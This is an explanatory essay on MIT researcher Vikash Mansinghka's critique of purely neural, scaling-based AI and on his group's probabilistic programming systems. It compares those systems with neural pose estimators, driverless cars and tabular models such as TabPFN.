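# Vikash Mansinghka's critique of purely neural, scaling-based AI

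## What Mansinghka objects to and what he proposes instead

Vikash Mansinghka is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a critic of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, which trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their numerical weights to fit data. The main way to improve these networks is scaling, which means using more data, more computation and larger models. Mansinghka argues that the resulting systems need too much data, give unreliable estimates of their own certainty, fail in unfamiliar conditions and are hard to inspect. He would rather give a machine an explicit world model, an internal representation of its surroundings made of objects, shapes and relations, and have it compute how probable each version of that model is. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, before the present AI boom, he was already arguing for building uncertainty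 and randomness into programming languages and the machines that run them.

Mansinghka runs the Probabilistic Computing Project at MIT, where he is a principal research scientist in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. According to an undated MIT Quest for Intelligence profile, *Vikash Mansinghka*, he also co-founded the start-ups Prior Knowledge, which Salesforce later bought, and Empirical Systems, which Tableau bought. By the time of MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President* (2025), he was on leave from MIT. The report mentions "GenWeb and other for-profit startups" that are meant to bring the group's open-source software to industry, but it does not name their founders.

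His nonprofit work centres on CHI-FRO, which dates from 2023 and aims to build computer models of the human mind. FRO stands for "focused research organization", which *Focused Research Organizations* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) defines as a nonprofit start-up with a single research bottleneck to remove. Marblestone and Gamick's own nonprofit, Convergent Research, first incubated CHI-FRO, and the Probabilistic Computing Foundation has incubated it more recently, according to Convergent Research's *CHI-FRO*. Convergent Research's staff page *Vikash Mansinghka* gives his title as "Co-Founder and Board Member", apparently of CHI-FRO. He therefore judges deep learning as a competitor, since his academic standing, his nonprofit and his earlier companies have all depended on the alternative. That is a good reason to give his measurements more weight than his forecasts.

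### The complaints and who makes them

Some of the harshest phrases in the coverage of Mansinghka's work come from other people. Ben Lorica, who hosted the podcast interview *Introducing model-based thinking into AI systems* (2016), described current AI as "data and compute-intensive". In that interview, Mansinghka said only that turning one photograph into a 3D model of a face is much harder than face recognition "just based on deep learning". In a 2019 article on the MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences site, the MIT writer Rob Matheson called deep-learning models "costly and limited". Mansinghka's own remarks in that article were about combining AI techniques.

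Mansinghka objects to how much data and money the scaling approach requires. In *Scaling Inference Mission*, a talk at MIT in November 2022, he said that industry's models often take "millions of dollars and years of processing" each (Mansinghka, 2022). In *Embodied Cognition*, a summer-course lecture, he added that the approach "requires internet-scale data", along with costly simulators and products that keep people supplying labels (Mansinghka, 2024). He contrasted this with videos of small children and orangutans driving golf carts, a skill he says they pick up in minutes.

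A listener at the 2024 lecture objected that people had designed the cart, and the world around it, to suit primates. Mansinghka replied that the capacity is far more general, since even larval zebrafish hunt in three dimensions, and an animal without a robust model of its surroundings starves. The reply makes it plausible that animals have good world models, but it also weakens the comparison, because a driver whose eyesight evolved did not learn to see in a few minutes. A fair test would compare a network's whole training with evolution plus childhood, or compare brief extra training of an already trained network with the golf-cart lesson. The complaint then becomes a design question about whether engineers can build in some of the starting knowledge that evolution supplied, instead of having networks learn it from data.

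Mansinghka himself also objects to brittleness, which he said in 2022 "persists" despite exponential growth in the money, energy and computation being spent. He drew most of his examples from driverless cars. He worried that nobody could tell how many orders of magnitude more it would take to reach the next level of reliability. He did not say that more data stops helping, so his claim is narrower than "scaling has failed" and harder to refute.

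Others have criticized neural systems' calibration, meaning how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right, more bluntly than Mansinghka has. MIT News' *Probabilistic AI that knows how well it’s working*, published in May 2023, opens with its writer's charge that conversational AI systems "confidently make up facts". In the same article, George Matheos, a co-author of the research, complained that many neural algorithms "just output one idea" and don't indicate whether other explanations would fit. Josh Tenenbaum, a close colleague of Mansinghka's, gives an example in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, from November 2025. A generative AI system read a distorted image of the word "uncertainty" as "CAPTCHA" and reported that it was highly certain. This was a single failure by an unnamed system at an event in 2024, so it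 doesn't show how common the fault is. Mansinghka usually makes the point by contrast, as in the 2022 talk, where he said that his approach, "unlike deep learning", lets a system know when it does not know.

Mansinghka shares the complaint that neural networks are hard to inspect. In 2022 he described a neural network as "large entangled vectors" and contrasted it with a small symbolic program that engineers can read and edit. In 2024 he said he wanted a machine to be able to move one object in its picture of a lecture hall without retuning the weights of a huge network. His project now uses the word "auditable" to mean that a person can see what an answer is based on and correct it.

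### How a probabilistic program reasons

Mansinghka's alternative starts from a generative model, a description of how data could have come about, which a computer can use to sample possible data. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices to define such a model. Suppose a program describes a cup and a table. It first places the cup at random, resting on the table with probability 0.9 or floating just above it with probability 0.1. It then randomly generates a camera reading. Because the camera is imperfect, the reading shows a gap under the cup with probability 0.2 if the cup rests on the table and 0.6 if it floats.

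Run forwards, the program invents scenes and pictures of them. Inference goes backwards: the picture is known and the position of the cup is not. The figures 0.9 and 0.1 are the prior, the probabilities of the hypotheses before the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each of them by the probability of the reading under that hypothesis, then divides by the total, and the result is the posterior. After one reading that shows a gap, the probability that the cup rests is

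0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75.

If a second reading arrives, the posterior from the first becomes the new prior. Provided the camera's errors are independent of one another, three gap readings in a row have this effect:

| Gap readings so far | Resting: prior × readings | Floating: prior × readings | Probability that the cup rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
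| 1 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.0072 | 0.0216 | 0.25 |

A sensible expectation survives one odd picture but not three. The steps are also visible, so someone who disagrees with the final 0.25 can find the number that produced it, such as the 0.2 for a false gap, and change it.

A computer can score two hypotheses, but not the endlessly many in a real scene, where the cup may have any position, tilt and shape. Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps many weighted guesses, reweights them as data arrive and copies the better ones. Suppose the program starts with 1,000 guesses, 900 of a resting cup and 100 of a floating one. After the first gap reading, each resting guess has a weight of 0.2 and each floating guess 0.6, for totals of 180 and 60. The algorithm then draws 1,000 new guesses in proportion to weight, which leaves about 750 resting and 250 floating. The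 second reading brings the split to about 500 and 500, and the third to about 250 and 750, as in the table.

The method also produces a second number with almost no extra computation. The average weights at the three readings were 0.24, 0.3 and 0.4. Their product, 0.0288, is the probability the program assigns to seeing three gaps at all (0.0072 + 0.0216). In a real problem the algorithm can only estimate this probability, but researchers can use the estimate to judge how close the guesses have come to ideal Bayesian reasoning. In this sense the AI could be called one "that knows how well it's working", in the words of the 2023 headline.

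None of this guarantees calibration, because Bayesian arithmetic carries any errors in the model through to the answer. If the program is well calibrated, then among a hundred scenes where it gives 0.75 for a resting cup, the cup rests in about 75. But if the real camera shows false gaps 40% of the time instead of 20%, the correct answer after one reading is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86, and the program's 0.75 is too low. Correlated errors do more damage. If all three gaps come from one smudge on the lens, they carry the information of a single reading, so the answer should still be 0.75, but the program reports 0.25.

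Mansinghka's remedy is the ignorance prior, a broad prior that assumes little so that the system can still accommodate unexpected data. He counts it as part of his answer to the bitter lesson, Richard Sutton's claim that general methods which exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In the cup program, it would mean treating the camera's error rate as another unknown. In the 2024 lecture, Mansinghka demonstrated the approach with a simulated robot that his group had given the wrong starting room. The program estimated both the robot's position and the reliability of its sensors. When the robot rolled into the corridor and the walls did not fit the map, the program first attributed the mismatch to bad sensors. As readings accumulated, a wrong starting position became the simpler explanation, and the program corrected it. He remarked in passing, without giving measurements,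 that deep-learning systems for the same task "can struggle" here.

### From the idea to working software

For a long time, the obstacle was that researchers had to derive the mathematics of a new inference algorithm by hand for every new model. Mansinghka's group has spent years developing languages that automate this work. In the 2016 interview, he described two early ones, Picture and Venture. A Picture program of about 50 lines could recover a 3D face from a single image. A Venture program of 60 lines could reproduce another group's system for describing trends in data in plain English. He acknowledged that Picture users still had to give the machine hints about how to search.

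Gen, which Marco Cusumano-Towner created in Mansinghka's group and presented in 2019, lets users write one program for the model and another for the inference, and supplies the mathematics that connects them. Mansinghka said he hoped to do for this broader set of methods what TensorFlow, Google's software library, had done for deep learning. Neural networks were part of the design from the start. Gen's first demonstration in computer vision, which inferred the pose of a human body, combined a graphics renderer, a neural network and probabilistic simulation.

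A small Gen program in the 2024 lecture shows how the work is divided between a generative part and an inference part. The generative part builds a floor and a ceiling from four triangles, picks a height and tilt for the camera, renders the distances the camera should measure, and adds noise. Gen records every random choice in what it calls a trace. The inference part takes a frame from a real depth camera, holds it fixed as the observation, and makes perhaps a thousand small changes to the camera's height and tilt, favouring those that explain the frame better. It starts the next frame from the height and tilt it last reached. The program has no concept of a chair, so when someone rolls one into view, it marks those pixels as unexplained and keeps tracking the room. However, a person wrote the floor and ceiling into this version, so it is not evidence that a machine can find such concepts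 for itself. Mansinghka answers that his group's fuller systems learn new objects as they appear, and that computers can learn the code of probabilistic programs from data.

SMCP3, the subject of the 2023 article, improves the guessing step. Blind guesses waste computation, so it helps to have, for instance, a neural network propose guesses based on the picture. Suppose the network proposes a floating cup half the time and a resting cup the other half. The algorithm divides each guess's weight by the probability that the network would propose it, giving 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36 for resting and 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 for floating. The ratio is still three to one and the answer is still 0.75, even though the network's proposal probabilities were far off. This correction needs the exact probability of each proposal, but a program that guesses in several random stages may reach the same guess by too many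 routes to count. SMCP3 lets any probabilistic program propose guesses and automates the correction. MIT News reported that it tracked 3D objects better than simpler sequential Monte Carlo methods. That is an improvement over methods of the same kind, and the article gives no comparison with a purely neural tracker.

The other standing objection was that this kind of inference is slow, and at the 2024 lecture Mansinghka asked how many listeners had heard this. His group's current reply is GenJAX, a version of Gen that runs on the graphics processors also used to train neural networks. Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026), with Mansinghka as last author, found its performance comparable to that of code experts had optimised by hand, so programmers give up little speed for the convenience of the language. The amount of computation the inference itself needs still depends on the problem.

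### A rival route, and what he concedes to the first one

The project aims for more than better statistical software. An undated statement headed "Probabilistic Computation Project", available in a copy on a Japanese research institute's site, describes the work as "an alternative shot-on-goal for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities). According to the statement, the results "suggest that it may be possible" to build systems that run on tens of watts, learn from one or a few examples and move between tasks without retraining. The firmer figures are for narrower claims, that programs need about a twentieth of the code experts would write by hand and that special-purpose chips can be 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient on probabilistic workloads. Neither figure compares a complete system with a neural network on the same task.

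A version of the claim also appears in the 2025 report of the MIT Quest for Intelligence, which describes an "alternate scaling route". The stated goal is to match or exceed the speed, robustness and flexibility of human intelligence with 100 to 1,000 times less computation than deep learning uses. The scaling vocabulary in both documents is deliberate. Mansinghka expects his methods to improve with more computation, but he disputes how that computation should be used.

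Mansinghka also acknowledges deep learning's successes. He called large-scale training "undeniably powerful" in 2022 and credited it with "incredibly impressive advances" in 2024. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024), which he co-wrote, acknowledges that current systems meet some of the criteria for a trustworthy partner in thought, some of the time. He told the 2022 audience that when he was a graduate student, "we just knew that offline machine learning didn't work. And we were wrong." ("Offline" here means training on a fixed body of data before use.) One reason for the mistake, he said, was that his hand-written training code was full of bugs. The method began to work for him and many others once TensorFlow automated the mathematics.

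Mansinghka tells the story to suggest that probabilistic programming is now where deep learning was before TensorFlow, held back by poor tools. Until about 2020, he advised outsiders to wait before using his tools. He may be right, but the expert in the story mistook a method's temporary problems for its limits, and Mansinghka could be making the same mistake about neural networks.

Mansinghka objects to relying on neural networks alone, but he includes them in the systems he proposes. In the approach described in the 2022 talk, large language models translate an English question into a probabilistic program, which then does the reasoning. A team he led in a US defence research competition on infant-level common sense combined a neural network with Bayesian inference about other agents' goals, and scored 98% on tasks modelled on infant development. His objection also varies by domain. In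 2024 he said that machine learning is doing "at least a very useful job" in some domains, but he was "not so convinced" about machines that must see and move in the physical world.

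## Recognising objects and driving cars

Mansinghka is most sceptical of neural networks in machines that must see and move, and his group has tested its own methods against them in this area. *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021), with Mansinghka as last author, describes a program that works out each object's pose (its position and orientation) from a single image recording colour and depth.

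### How 3DP3 works out a scene

The program first learns the shape of each object from five depth images taken from different angles. It divides a box of space into small cubes and starts each one with a 0.5 probability of being full. If a camera ray passes through a cube, the cube is empty, and if the ray stops there, the cube is full. Cubes hidden behind the surface, such as those inside a closed box, stay at 0.5 even after all five views. The researchers made this stage easy by placing each object alone in a rectangular room and telling the program which object it was and where it started.

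Next the program proposes a scene, which consists of objects, their poses and a tree of contacts. Each object either has its own pose anywhere in the scene or lies with one face flat against a face of another object. With three objects there are 16 possible trees, and the program initially gives them equal probability.

It then renders the depth image that the proposed scene would produce and compares it with the camera's. Each point in the camera's image gets the score

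C / B + (1 − C) × n / (K × v)

where n is the number of rendered points within a small distance r of it, K is the total number of rendered points, and v is the volume of a sphere of radius r. C is the chance that a reading is stray, and B is the volume of the whole scene. Multiplying the scores of all the points gives the probability of the picture, given that scene. If the scene has nothing near a point, n is zero but the score is still C / B, so a few stray readings cannot rule out a scene that otherwise fits.

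Finally, the program revises the scene through many small random changes. It may nudge an object, or detach it from its support and attach it to something else. Leaving aside a correction for how the program picks its changes, it always keeps a change that makes the scene more probable, and half the time it keeps a change that halves the probability. Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape from a merely decent answer. Contacts between objects also help, because the pixels that show one object can then help determine the pose of another. If a clamp lies flat on a box, the visible top of the box largely determines the clamp's height and tilt.

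### The test against DenseFusion

Gothoskar and colleagues tested 3DP3 on 2,949 real images of 21 household objects from YCB-Video, a standard collection of tabletop scenes. They compared it with DenseFusion, a neural network that estimates poses from colour and depth. They gave 3DP3 the identities of the objects in each image. They counted a pose as correct if the object's surface lay, on average, within a set distance of where it should have been. The table shows the average of their results over the 21 objects, with each object weighted equally.

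| Error allowed | 3DP3 | 3DP3 without contacts | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| 1 cm | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| 2 cm | 97% | 97% | 97% |

3DP3 places objects more precisely than DenseFusion, but its lead disappears when errors of up to 2 cm are allowed. Most of the lead comes from rendering the scene and comparing it with the input, since modelling contacts between objects adds only about two percentage points even at the strictest threshold. These results don't quite match Mansinghka's talks, in which 3DP3 corrects large, nonsensical errors. The measure may hide some of those errors because it uses only the distance to the nearest piece of surface, and an upside-down bowl can still lie close to the right place. DenseFusion placed the bowl within 1 cm in 56% of the bowl's images and within 2 cm in 94%, while 3DP3 achieved 96% at both distances.

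On these real images, however, 3DP3 starts from DenseFusion's pose estimates and then improves them. This complicates Mansinghka's claim, in the MIT EECS article *Machines that see the world more like humans do*, that DenseFusion needs thousands of training examples for each type of object and 3DP3 only a few. The claim fairly describes how 3DP3 learns shapes, but its score on real images depended on the five pictures plus everything DenseFusion had already learned. YCB-Video comes with 113,198 real training images, according to *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025). The experiment shows that a network plus a renderer beats the network alone. Mansinghka came close to saying this when he told MIT EECS he was surprised that "only a little bit of model-based inference" could fix the errors.

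A second test supports the claim about data better. The group made 2,000 synthetic images of awkward scenes, and this time 3DP3 found its own starting poses by clustering the unexplained depth points and trying 24 orientations for each cluster. Averaged over five objects, its estimates were within 1 cm nearly every time when an object stood alone, compared with 55% of the time for DenseFusion. When part of the object was outside the picture, 3DP3 scored 82% and DenseFusion 15%. When another object partly hid it, 3DP3 scored 68% and DenseFusion 52%, though DenseFusion did better on two of the five objects. A second network, Robust6D, did worse than DenseFusion in all these conditions. However, the group designed this test itself, and rendered images suit 3DP3 because it models the world with a renderer.

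3DP3 is also slow. Gothoskar and colleagues reported that it was about 20 times slower than DenseFusion, and by his November 2022 talk Mansinghka said it was "about eight times slower". He later gave DenseFusion's speed as about four images a second, so at eight times slower 3DP3 would process about one image every two seconds. That might be fast enough for a robot tidying a table, but it is far too slow for a car.

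### The clamp that floats

3DP3 can represent an object as lying flat against another or as having an independent pose, but it can't represent leaning. In his 2024 lecture, Mansinghka used a picture of a clamp leaning on a coffee can to show that the program need not force every scene to fit the contacts written into it. The program put the clamp in the right place and reported it as floating in space.

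The calculation is the same as for the cup in the previous section. If the program lays the clamp flat, the rendered clamp no longer matches the camera's depth readings, and the score falls. A floating pose has a low prior probability, because the prior is spread over every position and angle, but it fits the readings so much better that it scores higher overall. This is an ignorance prior, and 3DP3 has one at every level: shapes can be any collection of cubes, objects may hang in the air, and the depth camera may be almost useless. Mansinghka contrasted this with a learned system trained only on flat contacts, which might infer them in every new scene.

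*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) tested one part of this idea. Its program, a successor to 3DP3, treats the camera's noise and its rate of stray readings as unknowns. The program first explains the picture with a single object and treats most of the remaining points as strays, then lowers its estimate of the stray rate as it adds objects. When the researchers fixed the noise at a low value and gave the program noisy images, it confused the 19 test objects more often, so the broad prior improves recognition when the camera is bad.

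A robot could use 3DP3's answer to pick up the clamp, but it would also predict from that answer that the clamp would stay in the air if somebody removed the coffee can. Broad priors keep the system from ruling out the scene it observes, but a person or a learning process still has to supply the missing concept of leaning.

### FoundationPose and the state of the art in 2026

DenseFusion was fairly easy to criticise by 2024, and in that year's lecture Mansinghka discussed FoundationPose, a newer system from the chip company NVIDIA. He showed clips from YCB-Video in which its poses overlapped the real objects but were not quite right. In an outdoor video, it failed at first to lock on to a car. After his group carefully adjusted its starting point, it followed the car for a while, then lost it as the car turned and a bicycle passed in front. His group's system followed two objects through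 the same video. He gave no error figures and did not say how he had chosen the clips, so this was a demonstration rather than a benchmark. The outdoor test was also hard for a network trained on synthetic scenes of everyday objects.

NVIDIA's own figures are much more favourable. *FoundationPose* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of 97.4 out of 100 on YCB-Video, using only 16 reference pictures of each new object and no retraining. On a stricter measure, which also penalises errors in the direction an object faces, the score was 91.5. Neither score is comparable with the percentages in the table above, because both combine many error thresholds. With four pictures, the system beat an earlier network that had 16. It tracked objects at about 32 frames a second, but took 1.3 seconds to find an object first.

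These results change the argument about data. In 2021, Mansinghka's approach needed five images of each object, while neural networks needed thousands. FoundationPose does most of its training once, in a large run on synthetic data that Mansinghka put at about 600 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and then needs only 16 pictures of each new object. His approach still avoids that large run, but for anyone who can download the trained network, needing 16 pictures instead of five makes little difference.

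FoundationPose is also less purely neural than its name suggests. It proposes many poses, renders the object in each one, compares the renderings with the camera's picture, adjusts the poses and picks the best. This process is close to the loop in 3DP3, except that neural networks do the adjusting and scoring, where Mansinghka would use probabilities. It lacks a joint model of the scene, in which one object can hide or support another, and a posterior to quantify how far the answer can be trusted.

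Two papers confirm that FoundationPose has trouble with hidden objects, as Mansinghka's clips showed. *You Only Touch Once* (2026) compared it with a touch-based method on four objects. When a hand covered more than half of the object, FoundationPose's errors in position and rotation both grew about 15-fold. *Tracing Back Error Sources to Explain and Mitigate Pose Estimation Failures* (2026) lists heavy occlusion, ambiguous symmetry and sensor noise as conditions in which its accuracy can fall severely. A touch sensor can work when the camera is blocked, but that isn't evidence about whether probabilistic programs would do better.

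Learned pose estimation has meanwhile kept improving. In the public BOP Challenge, the best score for objects not seen in training rose from 67.4 in 2023 to 82.1 in 2024. Nguyen and colleagues noted that this was close to the 85.6 that the best 2023 system scored on objects it *had* seen. They found that the main bottleneck was now the earlier step of spotting the object in the picture. In October 2026, Wang, Hu and colleagues reported in *WAPR* that their system scored 84.5 across the competition's seven core datasets, where FoundationPose scores 73.4. That version takes about 51 seconds per image, but a faster one scores 80.6 in under a second. On a dataset known for heavy occlusion, the new system scored 75.5 and FoundationPose 67.4 when both started from the same detections and the same number of guesses.

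More synthetic data and better training produced much of this gain, as an advocate of scaling would predict. The system also renders and compares, needs a 3D model of every object, and uses human labels that mark which objects look the same after a rotation. Removing those labels lowers the score by 1.7 points in Wang and colleagues' tests. Their comparison includes none of Mansinghka's systems, so his group's lead over DenseFusion in 2021 is weak evidence of how well its systems would do now.

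### The group's newer vision work

The group's later systems differ in how much they rely on neural networks. Bayes3D uses none. It learns an object from a few views and searches for poses from coarse to fine on a graphics processor, fast enough to track objects in real time. Gothoskar and colleagues found that it needed orders of magnitude less data than small neural networks to judge the angle of a mug, or to tell a hammer from a dumbbell behind a box of crackers. The networks had about 7 million and 3 million parameters and learned these tasks from scratch, so the result doesn't show how Bayes3D would compare with FoundationPose, which is pretrained. The comparison is useful mainly for assessing calibration. When the mug's handle is hidden, Bayes3D spreads its probability over all the angles that would hide it, whereas many pose estimators would return a single guess.

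*3D Neural Embedding Likelihood* (Zhou, 2023), a joint project of Google DeepMind and MIT, took the opposite approach. A neural network describes the colour image, and a probabilistic model combines that description with depth data to infer the whole scene. Zhou reported accuracy on YCB-Video similar to that of the best systems of the time, and greater robustness in difficult conditions.

The most recent system, *GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), also combines the two. Mansinghka is a co-author, and Josh Tenenbaum is the last author. GenMatter replaces the fixed library of rigid objects with small blobs of matter that represent the scene, and it groups the blobs that move together so it can follow things that bend. It runs on GenJAX, the group's software for graphics processors.

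GenMatter did best where motion was the only clue. In clips of moving dots, its groupings of dots into objects explained 86% of the variation between clips in the judgments of 150 people, compared with 4% for a neural competitor. On 140 videos of rotating objects camouflaged against their backgrounds, it labelled 94% of pixels correctly, compared with 87% for the better of two learned systems. It had no clear advantage on ordinary videos, where it scored 0.79 and CoTracker3, a learned tracker, scored 0.78, with margins of error far wider than the difference.

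Li and colleagues describe the core of GenMatter as a few kilobytes of code that needs no training for the task. For ordinary video, though, it needs large pretrained networks to supply depth, motion and appearance data, and another network to outline the objects in the first frame. The researchers acknowledge that it tracks poorly when an object disappears completely behind another, which is similar to the fault Mansinghka found in FoundationPose. GenMatter is good evidence for adding a structured model on top of neural networks.

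### Driverless cars

Mansinghka draws his most ambitious conclusions from driving. In 2024 he said that the failures of autonomous driving have fundamentally been failures of perception, not of the planning that follows it. He showed a clip of a Tesla following a truck that was carrying traffic lights, which appeared on the car's display to be flying towards it. In another clip, the display kept changing how it identified a horse-drawn buggy. He also mentioned T-shirts with printed patterns that hide the wearer from detection software. A person would rarely make these mistakes, but a few clips cannot show how often they happen or whether they cause crashes.

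Mansinghka's economic argument, that nobody can tell what the next level of reliability will cost, is stronger. His example in 2022 was Argo AI, a well-funded driverless-car company that closed that year while its technology was still improving. In 2024 he added a curve that Starsky Robotics, a driverless-truck company, had published after it failed. The curve rises as a company collects data, then flattens at a height nobody can predict. A company is therefore betting that the curve will flatten above the level needed to remove the driver, and it may have to spend most of the money before finding out.

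Since then at least one company has won a version of that bet. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week across six US metropolitan areas. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re had earlier compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The study is not fully independent, because Waymo's staff helped to write it and the company chooses where its cars drive. Still, the gap is large, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that neural-network perception is too brittle for the road.

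It is less clear whether Waymo counts as a success for scaling. Its cars rely heavily on neural networks, but they also carry laser scanners and radar, use detailed maps made in advance, and have been through enormous amounts of simulated driving. Engineers supplied much of that structure, and Mansinghka pointed out in 2022 that the industry's simulators depend on human knowledge of how the world works. Tesla is a purer test of scaling, because it relies on cameras and a large network that learns to drive from recorded examples. When it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it kept an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. So the best evidence for driverless cars comes from a hybrid, although not the kind Mansinghka proposes. Waymo's record doesn't show that probabilistic programs would have produced driverless cars sooner or for less money.

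His narrower point about cost still holds despite Waymo's success. Alphabet could afford to keep paying for more than a decade without knowing where the curve would flatten, but Argo's backers were not willing to. In his 2022 talk, he also made the firmer prediction that Silicon Valley's reliance on data and simulation cannot produce a technology that works everywhere in the world. As a test for his own side, he proposed moving a perception system from Boston to Bombay "without hitting anyone or anything". This is a good test because vehicles, road markings and driving habits differ between the two cities, so a system that had merely memorised Boston would fail. A fair test would need the same sensors and the same allowance of local maps and data for both sides, and enough miles to compare their collisions with those of local drivers. His group's published results come from tabletops and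 short videos, so it is much further from such a test than Waymo is.

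## Querying databases and forecasting time series

Tables and time series suit Mansinghka's methods better than street scenes do, because the columns already have names and there is often too little data to train a neural network from scratch. *GenSQL* (Huot, Ghavami and colleagues, 2024, with Mansinghka as last author) describes his group's main system for tables. The system extends SQL, the standard language for querying databases, so that users can ask what is probable given the data in a table, as well as what the table contains.

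### How GenSQL answers a query

GenSQL needs a generative model of the table, which another program usually learns from the data. In the group's experiments that program was CrossCat, an older system of Mansinghka's. CrossCat groups columns that depend on one another, then clusters the rows separately for each group of columns. Many such arrangements may fit the same table, so CrossCat produces several models, each a small probabilistic program. The researchers used 10 or 12 at a time.

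GenSQL can use any model that generates sample rows, computes the probability density of particular values, and computes the probability of an event such as "age over 60". The model must be able to do each of these given what the user already knows about the row. An expert can write such a model by hand.

One of the paper's queries searches the records of a clinical trial from the COVID-19 pandemic. It first selects participants whose body mass index (BMI) lies between 20.3 and 38.4, which leaves out the most extreme 5% of Americans at each end. For each remaining participant, it holds the other columns at their recorded values, such as age, smoking, exercise and self-rated health, and computes how probable the model makes the recorded BMI. It returns everyone for whom the figure is below 0.01. (BMI is continuous, so this is strictly a probability density and not the chance of one exact value.)

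The query found eight people with BMIs from 33 to 38, all of whom said they exercised and had above-average health. These BMIs are not extreme, but they are unusual for people who give those answers. A muscular participant could have given them truthfully. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce generative AI for databases*, from July 2024, GenSQL "identified mislabeled clinical trial data". Huot and colleagues claim less in their paper. They present the query as a way to find probable errors and do not report that anyone checked the eight records.

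### The patient from an under-represented group

MIT News called GenSQL's models "auditable", since people can see which data a model uses, and said they provide "calibrated uncertainty". It gave the example of a cancer patient from a minority group with few members in the dataset. If a doctor used GenSQL to predict how different treatments would work for this patient, it would report how uncertain its answer was instead of confidently recommending the wrong treatment.

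Using several models at once can show when a prediction is uncertain. Suppose 12 models predict whether a treatment will work. For a patient who resembles thousands of others in the table, all 12 might give a probability near 0.6. For a patient who resembles only three others, some might give 0.3 and others 0.9, because three cases fit many explanations, and the doctor would see that the models disagree. But all 12 models can make the same mistake. If a patient belongs to a group in which the treatment works differently, but looks like the majority in every recorded column, the models may put her in a majority cluster and all give about 0.6.

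Only a comparison with real outcomes can show which of these happens, and Huot and colleagues did not make one. They measured running times, compared the code that different systems require, and presented two case studies. They also proved that GenSQL's answers match what the model implies exactly for some models, and converge to it with more computation for others. These proofs guard against errors in GenSQL's calculations, but not against a poor model. The paper's evaluation therefore does not test MIT News's claim of calibration.

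### Faster than what?

MIT News also reported that GenSQL was 1.7 to 6.8 times faster than "popular baseline methods that use neural networks". In the paper, those figures come from a comparison with BayesDB, a probabilistic database system that Mansinghka and others presented in 2015, so they are not evidence about the speed of neural networks. The paper's introduction calls BayesDB only "the most closely related baseline", and the evaluation section identifies it by name. Over ten queries, GenSQL took 0.41 seconds on average and BayesDB took 1.77. Huot and colleagues attribute the gain to a faster modelling program, the reuse of repeated calculations and a faster programming language.

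Huot and colleagues tested how accurately GenSQL could generate synthetic versions of 943 measurements of gene activity in *E. coli* bacteria with engineered genetic circuits. They compared it with a generalized linear model, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, and with CTGAN, a pair of neural networks in which one generates rows and the other is trained to distinguish them from real rows. In the plots, GenSQL's synthetic data follow the curved relationships between genes. The linear model does not capture these curves, and CTGAN's data do not match the real measurements well either.

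The researchers gave no error scores for this comparison and ran CTGAN at its default settings. They also acknowledged that 943 examples were too few for it. The result supports Mansinghka's complaint that neural networks need a lot of data, but only for networks trained from scratch.

### TabPFN, a neural network trained on invented tables

Prior Labs' TabPFN does nearly all its learning before it sees the user's data. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its developers pretrained it on millions of simulated tables. A user supplies a table with known outcomes and some new rows without them. TabPFN processes the whole table and returns a probability for each new row in one pass, without adjusting its weights.

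This works very well. In *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a single pass outperformed a wide range of earlier methods, many of them carefully tuned, on tables with up to 10,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark of 51 tables. It also came first of 52 on ScoringBench, which scores the whole range of outcomes a method predicts, not just its best guess. Tuned conventional networks still did better on very large tables. They also did better on tests with a later period or a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital, except on tables with up to 100,000 rows, where TabPFN-3.5 matched them.

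TabPFN's calibration is also good. *TabTune* (2025) found an average gap of less than 0.05 between TabPFN's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, while the gap for ensembles of decision trees often exceeded 0.08. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested TabPFN on numerical descriptions of images, text and sound. TabPFN had the best average rank for calibration, although logistic regression was slightly more accurate.

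Ebrahim (2026) ran a harder test in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*. Real patients either have an event or don't, so nobody knows what their true risk was. Ebrahim therefore simulated patients with known risks and compared three pretrained networks with a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. TabPFN-3.5's average error was equivalent to the regression's in 44 of 48 scenarios, within a margin fixed in advance, and smaller in the other four, which each had only 200 patients and an event rate of 3%. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, the regression's risk estimates were too extreme, while TabPFN's tended to be slightly too cautious, contrary to the overconfidence that Mansinghka's side expects from neural networks.

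Ebrahim's results are less encouraging for the cancer patient in the MIT News example. Even with 3,000 patients, an event rate of 3% gives only about 90 events, and no method produced risks close to the truth in more than half of the samples. On real clinical data, no model stayed calibrated when the event rate differed between populations, though recalibrating with 500 local patients largely fixed this. Ebrahim did not test GenSQL, but there is no obvious reason why a shortage of cases would affect it less.

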